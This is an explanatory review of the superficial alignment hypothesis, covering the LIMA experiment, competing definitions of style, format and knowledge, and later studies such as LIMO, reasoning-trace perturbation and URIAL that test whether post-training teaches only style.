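# Format versus knowledge: what the superficial alignment hypothesis claims and whether it can be tested

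## The hypothesis and the experiment it came from

Developers build large language models in two broad stages. The model learns to predict text in the first stage, which is by far the longer, and learns to behave like an assistant in the second. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that nearly everything the model knows and can do comes from the first stage, and that the second mostly teaches it a style of answering.

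*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis and reported the first experiment on it. The title is short for "Less Is More for Alignment", and the team, mostly at Meta AI, also gave that name to the model they trained. "Alignment" here means training a model to suit its tasks and its users' preferences. It doesn't cover larger questions about what goals an AI system might come to have.

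### From text predictor to assistant

The first stage is pretraining. The model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters, or weights (the numbers that make up the network), to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). LIMA started from Meta's LLaMA, which has 65 billion parameters in its largest version. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained that version on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 21 days on 2,048 processors. Web pages made up 82% of the training mixture. The rest was code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and, at 2%, questions and answers from Stack Exchange.

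Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Fortune (2022) gave the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well write more phrases of the same sort instead of an explanation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how a base model and a tuned model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, supplies George W. Bush and then runs on about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, replies in two sentences that Bush was president that year and served from January 2001 to January 2009. Comparisons like this make the hypothesis attractive because both models give the right name in their first three words, and the tuned model differs in treating the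 words as a question, answering it and stopping.

Post-training is all training after pretraining. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example prompts, pair each with the response they want, and train the model to predict those responses. The task is still next-token prediction, but on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare whole answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns from their choices to score answers, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting far from where it started. The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a tuned GPT-3 that OpenAI presented in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). A newer, related method, reinforcement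 learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. It got its name only in 2024, after LIMA was published.

In-context learning does not change a model's weights. The user puts instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model performs the task based on them. The effect can be large. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, Touvron and colleagues measured 23.8% for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with no examples in the prompt and 39.9% with 64. A base model's score therefore depends a lot on the prompt, which makes it hard to say what the model can and cannot do.

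### The claim and its corollary

The idea predates the name "superficial alignment hypothesis". When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it suggested that the tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone. OpenAI reasoned that the tuning could not have taught the model much that was new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

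Zhou and colleagues made this a general claim. They write that a model gets its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" from pretraining, and that what it learns from alignment is which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. Roughly, this means that a base model can continue a forum quarrel, a recipe or a legal code, each in its own style, because its training text contained all of them. Alignment picks out the small share of those styles that suits an assistant.

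They draw the corollary that if the hypothesis is correct, and alignment is largely a matter of learning style, then "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model. While the hypothesis is about where a model's abilities come from, the corollary is about how much data it takes to get a usable assistant, which a laboratory can test directly.

Zhou and colleagues support the corollary by citing *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), which shares an author with their own paper. Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues trained 7,680 models to find out when extra examples help. They used four sizes of T5, a Google model, and gave each between 32 and 2,048 examples of a task. Where the task restricted the possible answers, a few hundred examples could make up for a very large difference in model size. On BoolQ, a set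 of yes-or-no questions about a passage, a T5 with 800 million parameters and 512 examples scored 82.5%, against 77.5% for GPT-3, which is over 200 times larger and had only the examples in its prompt. Extra examples helped much less on open questions. On TriviaQA, where the model has to supply a fact unaided, going from 32 examples to 2,048 changed the score by less than two points, while a step up in model size roughly doubled it.

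Kirstain and colleagues explain the contrast with a question about the capital of Micronesia. If the options are Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir, a model can rule out the two famous capitals and guess between the others, a strategy that also works on other questions. Without options, it must already have Palikir stored. The contrast is decent evidence for half of the later hypothesis, that a modest set of examples does not teach a model many facts. It is weaker evidence that a small set is enough, since scores on several of the restricted tasks were still rising at 2,048 examples.

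### A thousand examples

To test the corollary, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from community forums and similar sites: 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction. They describe the other 250 as written by hand, but they wrote 200 of those answers themselves and took the last 50, lightly edited, from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks.

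LIMA aims for varied prompts and responses in a consistent style. From Stack Exchange it takes the top answers to popular questions, leaving out any that are very short or very long, use the first person, or refer to other answers. In the wikiHow texts it replaces the customary opening "This article" with "The following answer". The responses the researchers wrote themselves mostly acknowledge the question and then answer it, in a consistent tone. Thirteen of the prompts ask for something harmful, and the responses to these decline in whole or in part and explain why.

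All this comes to about 750,000 tokens, or one for every 1.9 million that LLaMA was pretrained on. Some of the Stack Exchange answers were probably already in the pretraining data, because Touvron and colleagues had included the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites. Such examples could hardly teach the model new facts, but they could teach it that this is the sort of text to produce when a user asks something.

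The training was ordinary except in how the team chose the final version of the model. Developers usually measure progress by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text held back from training, but here perplexity got worse as the answers got better. The team instead chose by hand, judging the answers to 50 development prompts.

For the test, they assembled 300 new prompts, 230 from a second group of authors and 70 from Reddit. The two groups of authors had been in contact, and Zhou and colleagues concede that the data reflect some shared habits. LIMA and a rival model each answered every prompt once. Crowd workers compared the two answers, imagining that they had asked a super-intelligent assistant the question, and marked either one answer or neither as significantly better.

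The headline figures give the share of cases in which the crowd judged LIMA's answer equal or better: 43% against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF. People therefore preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases. Agreement between human judges was 78% to 82%, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of two judges calls a tie. The pattern was much the same when GPT-4 replaced the crowd as judge, and GPT-4 picked LIMA's answer over its own in 19% of cases.

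The team collected every rival answer in April 2023, from products that their makers have since replaced, so the percentages don't show how a model trained on a thousand examples would compare with a current assistant. They were startling at the time because DaVinci003 had been trained with RLHF, which many people thought indispensable, and a model trained without RLHF did well against it.

Zhou and colleagues also rated 50 of LIMA's answers by hand, without comparing them with another model's. They judged 25 excellent and 19 adequate, and 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. Because 43 of the prompts resembled examples in the training data, the team added 13 unfamiliar prompts to the other 7. LIMA gave excellent answers to 9 of these 20 prompts and failed 4. The proportions are close to those in the first set, but 20 answers are weak evidence that the model generalises.

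Two smaller experiments bear more directly on the hypothesis. In the first, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade the results for helpfulness on a six-point scale. The grades stayed flat even when the sample grew 16-fold. Filtering the answers for quality and style, with the number of examples held constant, raised the grade by half a point.

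The second concerned conversation. None of the 1,000 examples had more than one exchange, and in 6 of 10 trial conversations LIMA lost track of the conversation within three exchanges. The team added 30 sample dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model gained the ability in pretraining and needed only a little further training to show it. That is a natural reading, but a model that learns new skills very quickly would produce the same numbers.

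### What the comparison measured

The LIMA experiment measured which of two open-ended answers people preferred. The test prompts ask for things like advice, recipes, letters and comic sketches, which have no answer key. The experiment did not measure accuracy on tasks with checkable answers. Touvron and colleagues had reported that the base model scored 50.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems scored by the final answer, and 23.7% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Zhou and colleagues published no matching scores for LIMA, so their results don't show whether the thousand examples improved the model's arithmetic, damaged it or left it unchanged. This gap matters because the hypothesis is about capabilities as well as style. People's preferences are an uncertain guide to capabilities, since OpenAI's labelers had already preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion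 parameters to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

LIMA was compared only with other tuned models. The study did not include LLaMA itself with a carefully written prompt, so it did not directly measure what fine-tuning added. GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 are also built on different base models from LIMA's, so when GPT-4 wins, the reason may be its pretraining, its post-training or both. The one clean comparison is with a version of Alpaca that the team made by fine-tuning the same LLaMA on 52,000 automatically generated examples. Human judges tended to prefer LIMA's answers. This shows that a thousand careful examples can beat 52,000 careless ones, which is evidence about the corollary more than about the hypothesis.

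Zhou and colleagues nonetheless wrote that their results "strongly" support the hypothesis, and many readers drew a blunter conclusion. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 1* that people came to describe fine-tuning as "just style transfer". Post-training has since grown well beyond what LIMA examined. By Lambert's rough figures, InstructGPT used about 10,000 instruction examples in 2022 and Tülu 3 about a million in 2024, and reinforcement learning now takes a rising share of the compute. Lambert, who has built several openly released models, thinks the LIMA paper gets some important intuitions right but the larger picture wrong.

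It is hard to say who is correct because the claim is so loosely stated. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) points out that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" all lack a precise definition. Supporters have offered as evidence that a few examples suffice, that changing a few parameters suffices, and that a good prompt suffices without training. These are separate facts about a model, and it is not obvious that they amount to one hypothesis. Critics have also picked the meanings that suit their objections. Before anyone can weigh the evidence, they need to specify what would have to be true of a model for the hypothesis to be right.

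## What style, format, skill and knowledge could mean

Zhou and colleagues word their claim in four ways. In the abstract, they write that a language model learns "almost all knowledge" in pretraining, and they do not mention capabilities. In the introduction, they write that alignment "can be a simple process" in which the model learns a "style or format" and so exposes knowledge and capabilities it already has. In the formal definition, they omit "can be" and write that alignment teaches a "subdistribution of formats". In the corollary, they write that alignment is "largely about learning style".

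Some of these claims can be true of a model while others are false. Suppose post-training teaches a model long division but no new facts. If "knowledge" means facts, the abstract's claim is true of this model, but the definition's is false because long division is a capability. Or suppose one laboratory trains a good assistant with a thousand examples, while another spends months on reinforcement learning and produces a model that proves theorems its base model could never prove. The introduction's claim that alignment can be simple is then true, but the second laboratory's model is a counterexample to the definition, which is about what alignment teaches in general.

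The corollary follows from the definition only if a model can also learn a style from a few examples, a premise that Zhou and colleagues leave out. This premise seems safe for a tone of voice but less safe for a "subdistribution of formats", which might be as intricate as the drafting conventions of tax law. If such formats take a million examples to learn, the hypothesis could be true and the corollary false.

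The vocabulary shifts again in an appendix, where Zhou and colleagues describe an early version of LIMA that could not reliably summarise an article as bullet points or write a text with prescribed parts. They added six examples with such requirements, such as a product page with three set headings. The new version then wrote a coffee shop's marketing plan under five required headings, although the training data contained no marketing plans. The team tried only a few prompts and printed two of the results, so this is more an anecdote than a measurement. Still, they write that six examples can "make or break the ability" to produce such text, which means they describe using headings and bullet points, about the plainest case of format, as an ability.

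### Facts and skills

Knowing a fact, such as that a dozen is twelve, is different from having a skill, such as multiplying by twelve. One can test the fact by asking for it, but testing the skill takes new cases. The hypothesis mentions "knowledge and capabilities", which suggests that Zhou and colleagues had both in mind, but other researchers use "knowledge" for both. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, define it in a footnote as "both the factual information and task execution skills" of a model. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, write of the "reasoning knowledge" that a model acquires in pretraining.

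This matters when someone reports that post-training adds no knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses, improves neither knowledge nor skills. They tested this with open-ended answers, which people and GPT-4 graded for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Such grading is a reasonable test of whether a model states more true facts, but a poor test of whether it has become better at algebra. They also warn against extending the conclusion to fine-tuning meant to add capabilities, which may need different data.

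### Four ways to define style or format

The most natural definition of style is whatever can change in an answer without changing whether the answer is right. A recipe, for example, can be curt or chatty and still produce the same omelette. Under this definition, the hypothesis is easy to test on questions with an answer key, because any real gain in accuracy after post-training must come from something other than style. The definition doesn't help with the letters and comic sketches in LIMA's test, which have no right answer to check against. It also makes style depend on the problem. Writing out the working makes no difference to 2 + 3 but a large difference to a competition problem, so the same habit would count as style for the first but not for the second.

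Format can mean layout, such as headings, bullet points, code blocks and paragraph length. A program can check most of this. Even layout is not fully separate from correctness, because five bullet points are a mistake if the user asked for three. The main problem is that this definition is too narrow for the hypothesis. For example, the base model that named George W. Bush and then kept writing about the governor of Florida did not differ from its tuned counterpart in its headings.

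A wider definition counts the order of reasoning steps as format. One can describe the steps of a worked solution without its numbers: restate the problem, compute an intermediate quantity, check it, continue. *Parrot Mind* (2023) builds on this idea with a theory that reasoning consists of a template, which is the same for every problem of a kind, and content, which varies. It proposes that models generalise by learning the templates, though it concedes that its experiments used few datasets and models. But the order of steps affects the answer, because a language model writes one token at a time and everything it has already written becomes input for the next token. A model that writes down an intermediate result can use it in later steps.

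The literal wording of the hypothesis suggests yet another definition, in which a format is one of the kinds of text that the model met in pretraining. Some notation helps here. Let k stand for a kind of text, such as a textbook solution or a forum reply. The chance that a base model gives a certain answer is then a weighted sum over the kinds:

P(answer | prompt) = Σₖ P(k | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, k)

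The hypothesis becomes the claim that post-training changes only P(k | prompt), the chance that the model writes text of kind k, and not how well it writes each kind. As an invented example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it writes like a careful mathematician and 30% of the time when it writes like a hurried forum user. If it writes like the mathematician in 20% of its replies and like the forum user in the rest, its accuracy is 42%. If post-training raises the mathematician's share to 95%, accuracy rises to 87%, although the model has not become better at either kind of writing. So "text by careful mathematicians" is a format in this sense, and choosing it makes the answers more accurate.

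This definition doesn't limit how finely texts can be divided into kinds. If "texts in which the answer is correct" counts as a kind, then every gain in accuracy is a choice of format, and no result could count against the hypothesis. A usable version has to distinguish kinds by features that a reader could recognise without knowing the right answer, such as whether the text shows working or what sort of author wrote it. Some later researchers stopped using everyday words like "format" and "knowledge" and looked at which tokens change or, as in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, at the length of a program.

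### One word problem under each definition

An invented example shows how far the definitions diverge. A base model is given this problem: "A shop receives seven boxes of a dozen eggs each, throws away nine broken eggs and packs the rest in cartons of five. How many cartons does it fill?" The model answers only "17", which is roughly what one gets by forgetting the broken eggs. Someone then runs the model again with the same weights, but starts its reply with the words "Seven boxes hold". This time the model continues with "84 eggs", subtracts 9 to get 75, and divides by 5 to get the correct answer, 15.

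Now suppose that post-training teaches the model to start all such replies with the working. What it has taught depends on the definition:

| Definition | Verdict on the change from 17 to 15 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Style as whatever leaves correctness alone | Not style | A wrong answer became a right one |
| Format as layout | More than format | Spreading "17" over four lines would not have corrected it |
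| Format as the order of steps | Format | The working now comes before the answer |
| Format as a kind of text | Format | The model writes a worked solution instead of an entry in an answer key |
| Knowledge as facts | No new knowledge | Nobody told the model that a dozen is twelve |
| Skill | Open to dispute | The model could do every step but did not do them unprompted |

Two researchers could agree on everything that happened here and still disagree about the hypothesis, because they define style differently. One who takes style to mean features that don't affect whether an answer is correct would count the rise in accuracy as a refutation. Another who takes it to mean the kind of text a model produces would see a switch to worked solutions, as the hypothesis predicts.

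Zhou and colleagues similarly report that, in preliminary experiments, the acknowledge-then-answer format of their hand-written examples "generally improves model performance". They guess that it helps the model form a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer, and compare it to the prompt "let's think step by step". According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), that prompt was enough to get large models to produce step-by-step solutions. Zhou and colleagues give no figures for the effect, and by "performance" they probably mean the general quality of open-ended answers. Still, if a format can help a model reason, then "format" in their hypothesis cannot be limited to features that have no effect on correctness. The kinds-of-text definition best fits both this remark and their wording.

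### Eight hundred worked solutions

In LIMO, Ye and colleagues extend LIMA's idea to competition mathematics. They propose that once a model has absorbed enough mathematics in pretraining, a few well-designed demonstrations will bring out sophisticated reasoning. They call these demonstrations "cognitive templates", which could mean a format or a skill.

They began with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve within four attempts. From the rest, they kept the 2,125 that a stronger model solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. Three reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), including DeepSeek-R1, then wrote solutions. They scored these solutions with a formula that gave 30% of the weight to length, 20% to checking words such as "verify", 25% to tentative words such as "perhaps", and 25% to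 connectives such as "therefore". They took the highest-scoring solution to each problem and kept the top 800.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on these examples. Its score rose from 16.5% to 63.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students that had 30 questions across two papers that year. On MATH500, a broader set of competition problems, its score rose from 79.4% to 95.6%. They also trained the same original model on two much larger datasets. Its AIME score reached 50.2% with 114,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, but fell from 16.5% to 6.5% with 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a collection with shorter conventional solutions.

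That fall is better evidence about format than the headline result is. Training on 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions probably didn't erase the mathematics the model had learned. A simpler explanation is that it moved the model towards text that shows less working, which lowered its accuracy.

Pretraining also mattered a great deal. Ye and colleagues gave an earlier set of 817 examples to Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and architecture whose pretraining data were poorer in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on the AIME, against 57.1% for Qwen2.5. The gap would probably have been smaller if the examples themselves had supplied the skill. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, adds that the smallest fine-tuning sets work best on larger models. Some evidence suggests that the result also holds on new problems. On the project's code page, GAIR-NLP's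 *LIMO* (2025), the team reports that the version trained on 817 examples scored 44.6% on the 2025 AIME, lower than on the 2024 questions but far above the starting model's score.

LIMO is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks. Alibaba had already post-trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before it was trained on LIMO's 800 examples. The solutions in those examples came from reasoning models, including R1, which DeepSeek had built using large-scale reinforcement learning. Much of the effort behind LIMO's reasoning therefore went into these earlier steps. The scoring formula also rewards length and certain words, so LIMO's design doesn't show whether the model learned to write at length and use words like "perhaps", or whether it benefited from better reasoning that long, hesitant solutions to hard problems may also tend to contain.

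### Changing the content and the order separately

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They took 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, damaged them in various ways, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version.

Some of the changes affected what the steps contained. The team swapped digits for random ones, so that a solution might assert that 1 + 1 = 3. They removed words such as "wait" and "but". In one version they used about the same number of solutions that had arrived at a wrong answer. Other changes affected how the steps fitted together. A language model split each solution into steps, and the team shuffled some of these, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other solutions. They altered only the thinking and left the tidy final write-up as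 it was. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3%, 57.2%, 56.1% |
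| Steps deleted (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3%, 53.5%, 49.5% |
| Steps from other solutions (33%, 67%, 100%) | 63.7%, 52.0%, 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure is what matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Their results support this when the damage is heavy but short of the maximum. Replacing 70% of the digits with random values lowered scores by 4.3 points, while shuffling 67% of the steps lowered them by 9.1 points and replacing 67% of the steps lowered them by 14.3.

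The contrast disappears at both ends of the scale. The model lost between 2.6 and 4.0 points when a third of the steps were shuffled, deleted or replaced, about as much as it lost from wrong answers or missing keywords. When every digit was random, it could hardly solve anything, a much worse result than any damage to the structure produced. Presumably the model can ignore noise as long as enough of the digits still make sense, and learns to write nonsense when none do. A solution that ends in a wrong answer may also be right in most of its steps. So the experiment shows that models tolerate a good deal of error in their examples, which is a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!"

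The small differences are not reliable either. Removing 20% of the keywords apparently did more harm (62.3%) than removing all of them (63.0%), which only makes sense as noise. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points. Ye and colleagues report an AIME score of 50.0% for QwQ-32B-Preview, while Li and colleagues report 33.3%.

Varying the length of the solutions had much larger effects. The model dropped from 84.8% to 70.4% on MATH500 and from 16.7% to 13.3% on the AIME after training on short solutions from NuminaMath. This matches the fall that LIMO reports with NuminaMath. After training on long solutions by QwQ, the model rose to 89.2% on MATH500 and 40.0% on the AIME, and its average AIME answer grew from 825 tokens to 15,902.

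### Later tests of the same idea

Several later papers also find that flawed solutions make good training material. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that a stronger model's solutions with wrong final answers could train a model better than correct solutions written by people. It suggests that this is because the machine-written text was closer to what the trained model would write anyway, and its steps were only partly wrong. This explanation fits the kinds-of-text definition, since it should be easier to shift a model towards text that it is already fairly likely to produce.

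*Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 unfiltered solutions with training on the 421 of them that were correct. The unfiltered set gave 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, against 43.3% for the filtered set. This is poor evidence that correctness doesn't matter, because the unfiltered set was more than twice as large and the filter had also removed many of the long attempts at hard problems.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports more radical results from small models trained from scratch on puzzles with checkable steps. Models trained on steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as models trained on correct steps, and did better on unfamiliar tasks. If this held in general, even the structure that Li and colleagues point to would be unnecessary.

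Puduppully and colleagues found that it holds only for easy problems. They used iGSM, a set of artificial grade-school word problems in which every quantity and dependency is recorded, so a program can check each step. Their models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems of up to 15 operations. Models trained with steps from a different problem still answered 82% of the problems within the training range correctly, but their accuracy fell steeply as the number of operations grew. They solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. Beyond the training range, they scored 16% to 17% on most levels, barely above the 15% they would have scored by always answering zero. Models trained with correct steps scored 83.3% on problems of 20 operations.

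A likely explanation is that the network can solve a short problem internally, whatever it writes down, but needs the written steps for a long one. Yet the steps need not be readable. When the team shuffled tokens at a rate of 10%, accuracy stayed as high as with clean examples, even on the long problems, although none of the written solutions passed the check. At 30%, accuracy fell to 43.5% on problems of 20 operations. Even when models were trained only on valid examples, 31.6% of their correct answers on the hardest problems came with invalid steps. These models had no pretraining, so the results are not direct evidence of where a large model's abilities come from. They do give reason not to assume that a solution that looks right records how the model found the answer.

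### Whether reasoning structure is format or skill

Part of what the models learned from these demonstrations is plainly format, including length and phrases like "Wait" and "Alternatively". The models that Li and colleagues trained on shuffled steps picked up all of this. Over 92% of these models' answers opened with a phrase of reconsideration when there was nothing yet to reconsider, and they referred to earlier cases that did not exist. A model can learn this format without getting better at solving problems. One that learned from solutions with two thirds of the steps deleted used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but it solved fewer problems. Much of the benefit also does not depend on the keywords, since a model that saw none in training kept about two thirds of the normal gain.

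The rest of the structure is in how each step depends on earlier ones. "Check the result before going on" is a template that fits any problem, but a model has to respond to the particular problem to decide which result looks wrong and what to do about it. In a person we would call that a skill. It is different from layout, and from style in the sense of something that doesn't affect whether the answer is correct.

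Some evidence suggests that small training sets transmit the outward marks of reasoning more dependably than the skill. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could recover after being given misleading reasoning, and LIMO did worst, despite a decent score when it worked alone. In a follow-up, models trained on less data were not always worse, but their results varied widely from one saved version to the next. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) discusses results from s1, another project that used a small set of reasoning examples. On the full 2024 AIME, training on 1,000 selected examples gave 56.7% and training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, a difference of one question. On the hardest AIME questions, however, scores rose with the number of examples. The paper's explanation is that a model needs only a little guidance on problems it can nearly solve, but much more data to build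 skills for problems it is not close to solving.

A model can also copy the content of a demonstration in its prompt where a person would copy the method. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that saw a worked example about arranging the digits 1 to 8 into two numbers as close together as possible, and then got a problem about divisibility by 22 that used the same digits. The model copied the example's rule of splitting the digits into groups that sum to about 18, which didn't help with the new problem.

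Even if the structure is a skill, the model may have had it before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues let the untrained models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With 2 to 16 attempts, the untrained models did about as well as the trained ones did with a single attempt. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved under 10% of one benchmark even with eight attempts, gained little from the training. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly made models do reliably what they could already do occasionally. In terms of the weighted sum, it changed how often the model writes in a certain way. Several of the models, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, were already assistants before this fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much of the skill came from pretraining.

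Li and colleagues also got these gains with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Ghosh and colleagues, however, had found that LoRA teaches a model little more than how to start a response and which stylistic words to use. The results probably differ because LoRA teaches whatever is in the examples. Ghosh and colleagues used chat and medical instructions, while Li and colleagues used long solutions to hard problems. If LoRA taught only style in general, the gains in competition mathematics would have to be a matter of style too.

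A skill that a model already has in part, and that a few thousand examples make dependable, fits neither half of "format versus knowledge". One can consistently call it format under the kinds-of-text definition, but the word then covers more and more. *LIMI* (2025) trained a model on only 78 examples of agent work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. It beat a model trained on 10,000 examples by 53.7 percentage points. If carrying out a long task also counts as format, it is hard to name anything a model could learn from examples that would not.

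## The case that post-training changes only style

According to the style reading of the hypothesis, post-training changes the wording and arrangement of a model's answers but not their content. Zhou and colleagues supported this indirectly by showing that a thousand training examples could produce a good assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing base models with their tuned versions one token at a time. They found that the two seldom predict different tokens, and that the differences are mostly in words like "However".

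### Where the two models disagree

At each step of writing, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Lin and colleagues had the tuned model answer a question, always taking the most probable token. At each position in the answer, they then gave the base model the question plus everything the tuned model had written so far, and noted how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. They called the position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

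Suppose the question is "A coat costs $80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" and the tuned model answers "To find the original price, divide 80 by 0.8. The coat cost $100." The answer has 17 tokens if each word, number and symbol counts as one. The base model might rank "To" only ninth as the first token, because in its training text a number alone more often follows such a question. If it ranks the tuned model's token first at the other 16 positions, those positions are unshifted, and one position in 17, or 5.9%, is shifted.

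Lin and colleagues found that, over 1,000 test questions, 77.7% of the tokens written by the chat version of Llama 2 7B (a Meta model with 7 billion parameters) were also the base model's most likely token, and 92.2% were among its three most likely. They examined three pairs of models of this size, one tuned with RLHF and two with supervised fine-tuning alone, and in all three only 5% to 7% of positions were shifted.

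The shifted words were also similar across the pairs. Many were courtesies ("Thank", "Hello", "glad") or words that open a list ("Here"). Others were part of refusals and warnings ("However", "cannot", "sorry"), and "Remember" often introduced a closing reminder. Words that carried facts mostly did not shift. For example, in an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model's first choices included the breed's name and details of its weight and length.

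The differences were largest at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranked better than fifth on average in the base model's list, and towards the end the base model gave it a probability close to 1. Lin and colleagues also report that the base model could write the Chihuahua answer fluently once they supplied the words "Thank you for asking! The".

This is strong evidence for recalled facts, because a model that had never learned about Chihuahuas could not produce the name from a polite opening. The percentages are harder to interpret, because any two competent models of English will agree on many tokens. After "in accordance with", for example, the next word is very likely to be "the". The 77.7% would be easier to interpret alongside a baseline, such as how often two unrelated base models agree.

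### Letting the base model write the whole answer

In the token test, the base model always continues an answer that the tuned model has begun. The important decision could therefore lie in a few early tokens, with the two models agreeing on everything after them. Asked about the coat with no help, the base model might add 20% of 80 to 80, write "$96" and stop, yet still agree on 16 of the tuned model's 17 tokens in the test.

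Lin and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second experiment, in which the base model writes the whole answer, guided only by a prompt. They call the method URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and the same for every question. It contains an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three sample questions with answers. One question is about renewable energy, and another asks the model to play a detective seeking a confession. The third asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the sample answer is a polite refusal. The sample answers include a greeting and, where it suits the question, numbered points and a closing remark.

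Lin and colleagues tried this on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary ones for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety, all on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were as follows:

| Base model | With a bare template | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
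| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

GPT-4's own answers scored 4.8. Sample answers in a plain style, without the general instructions, raised Llama 2 7B only to 3.18, so the presence of examples alone does not explain the result. Llama 2 7B's factuality score rose from 3.14 to 4.16, although the prompt contains no facts that would help with most of the questions. Either the prompt led the model to state facts it had already learned, or GPT-4 gives higher factuality scores to answers that are well presented. The first explanation supports the claim that post-training changes only style, while the second is a reason to distrust the scores.

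Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents. Models prompted with URIAL were weak at coding and mathematics, as were the other open models.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more base models. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, which had supplied only 8% of Lin and colleagues' instructions. The tuned versions came out ahead on average for every model, often by a wide margin:

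| Base model | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

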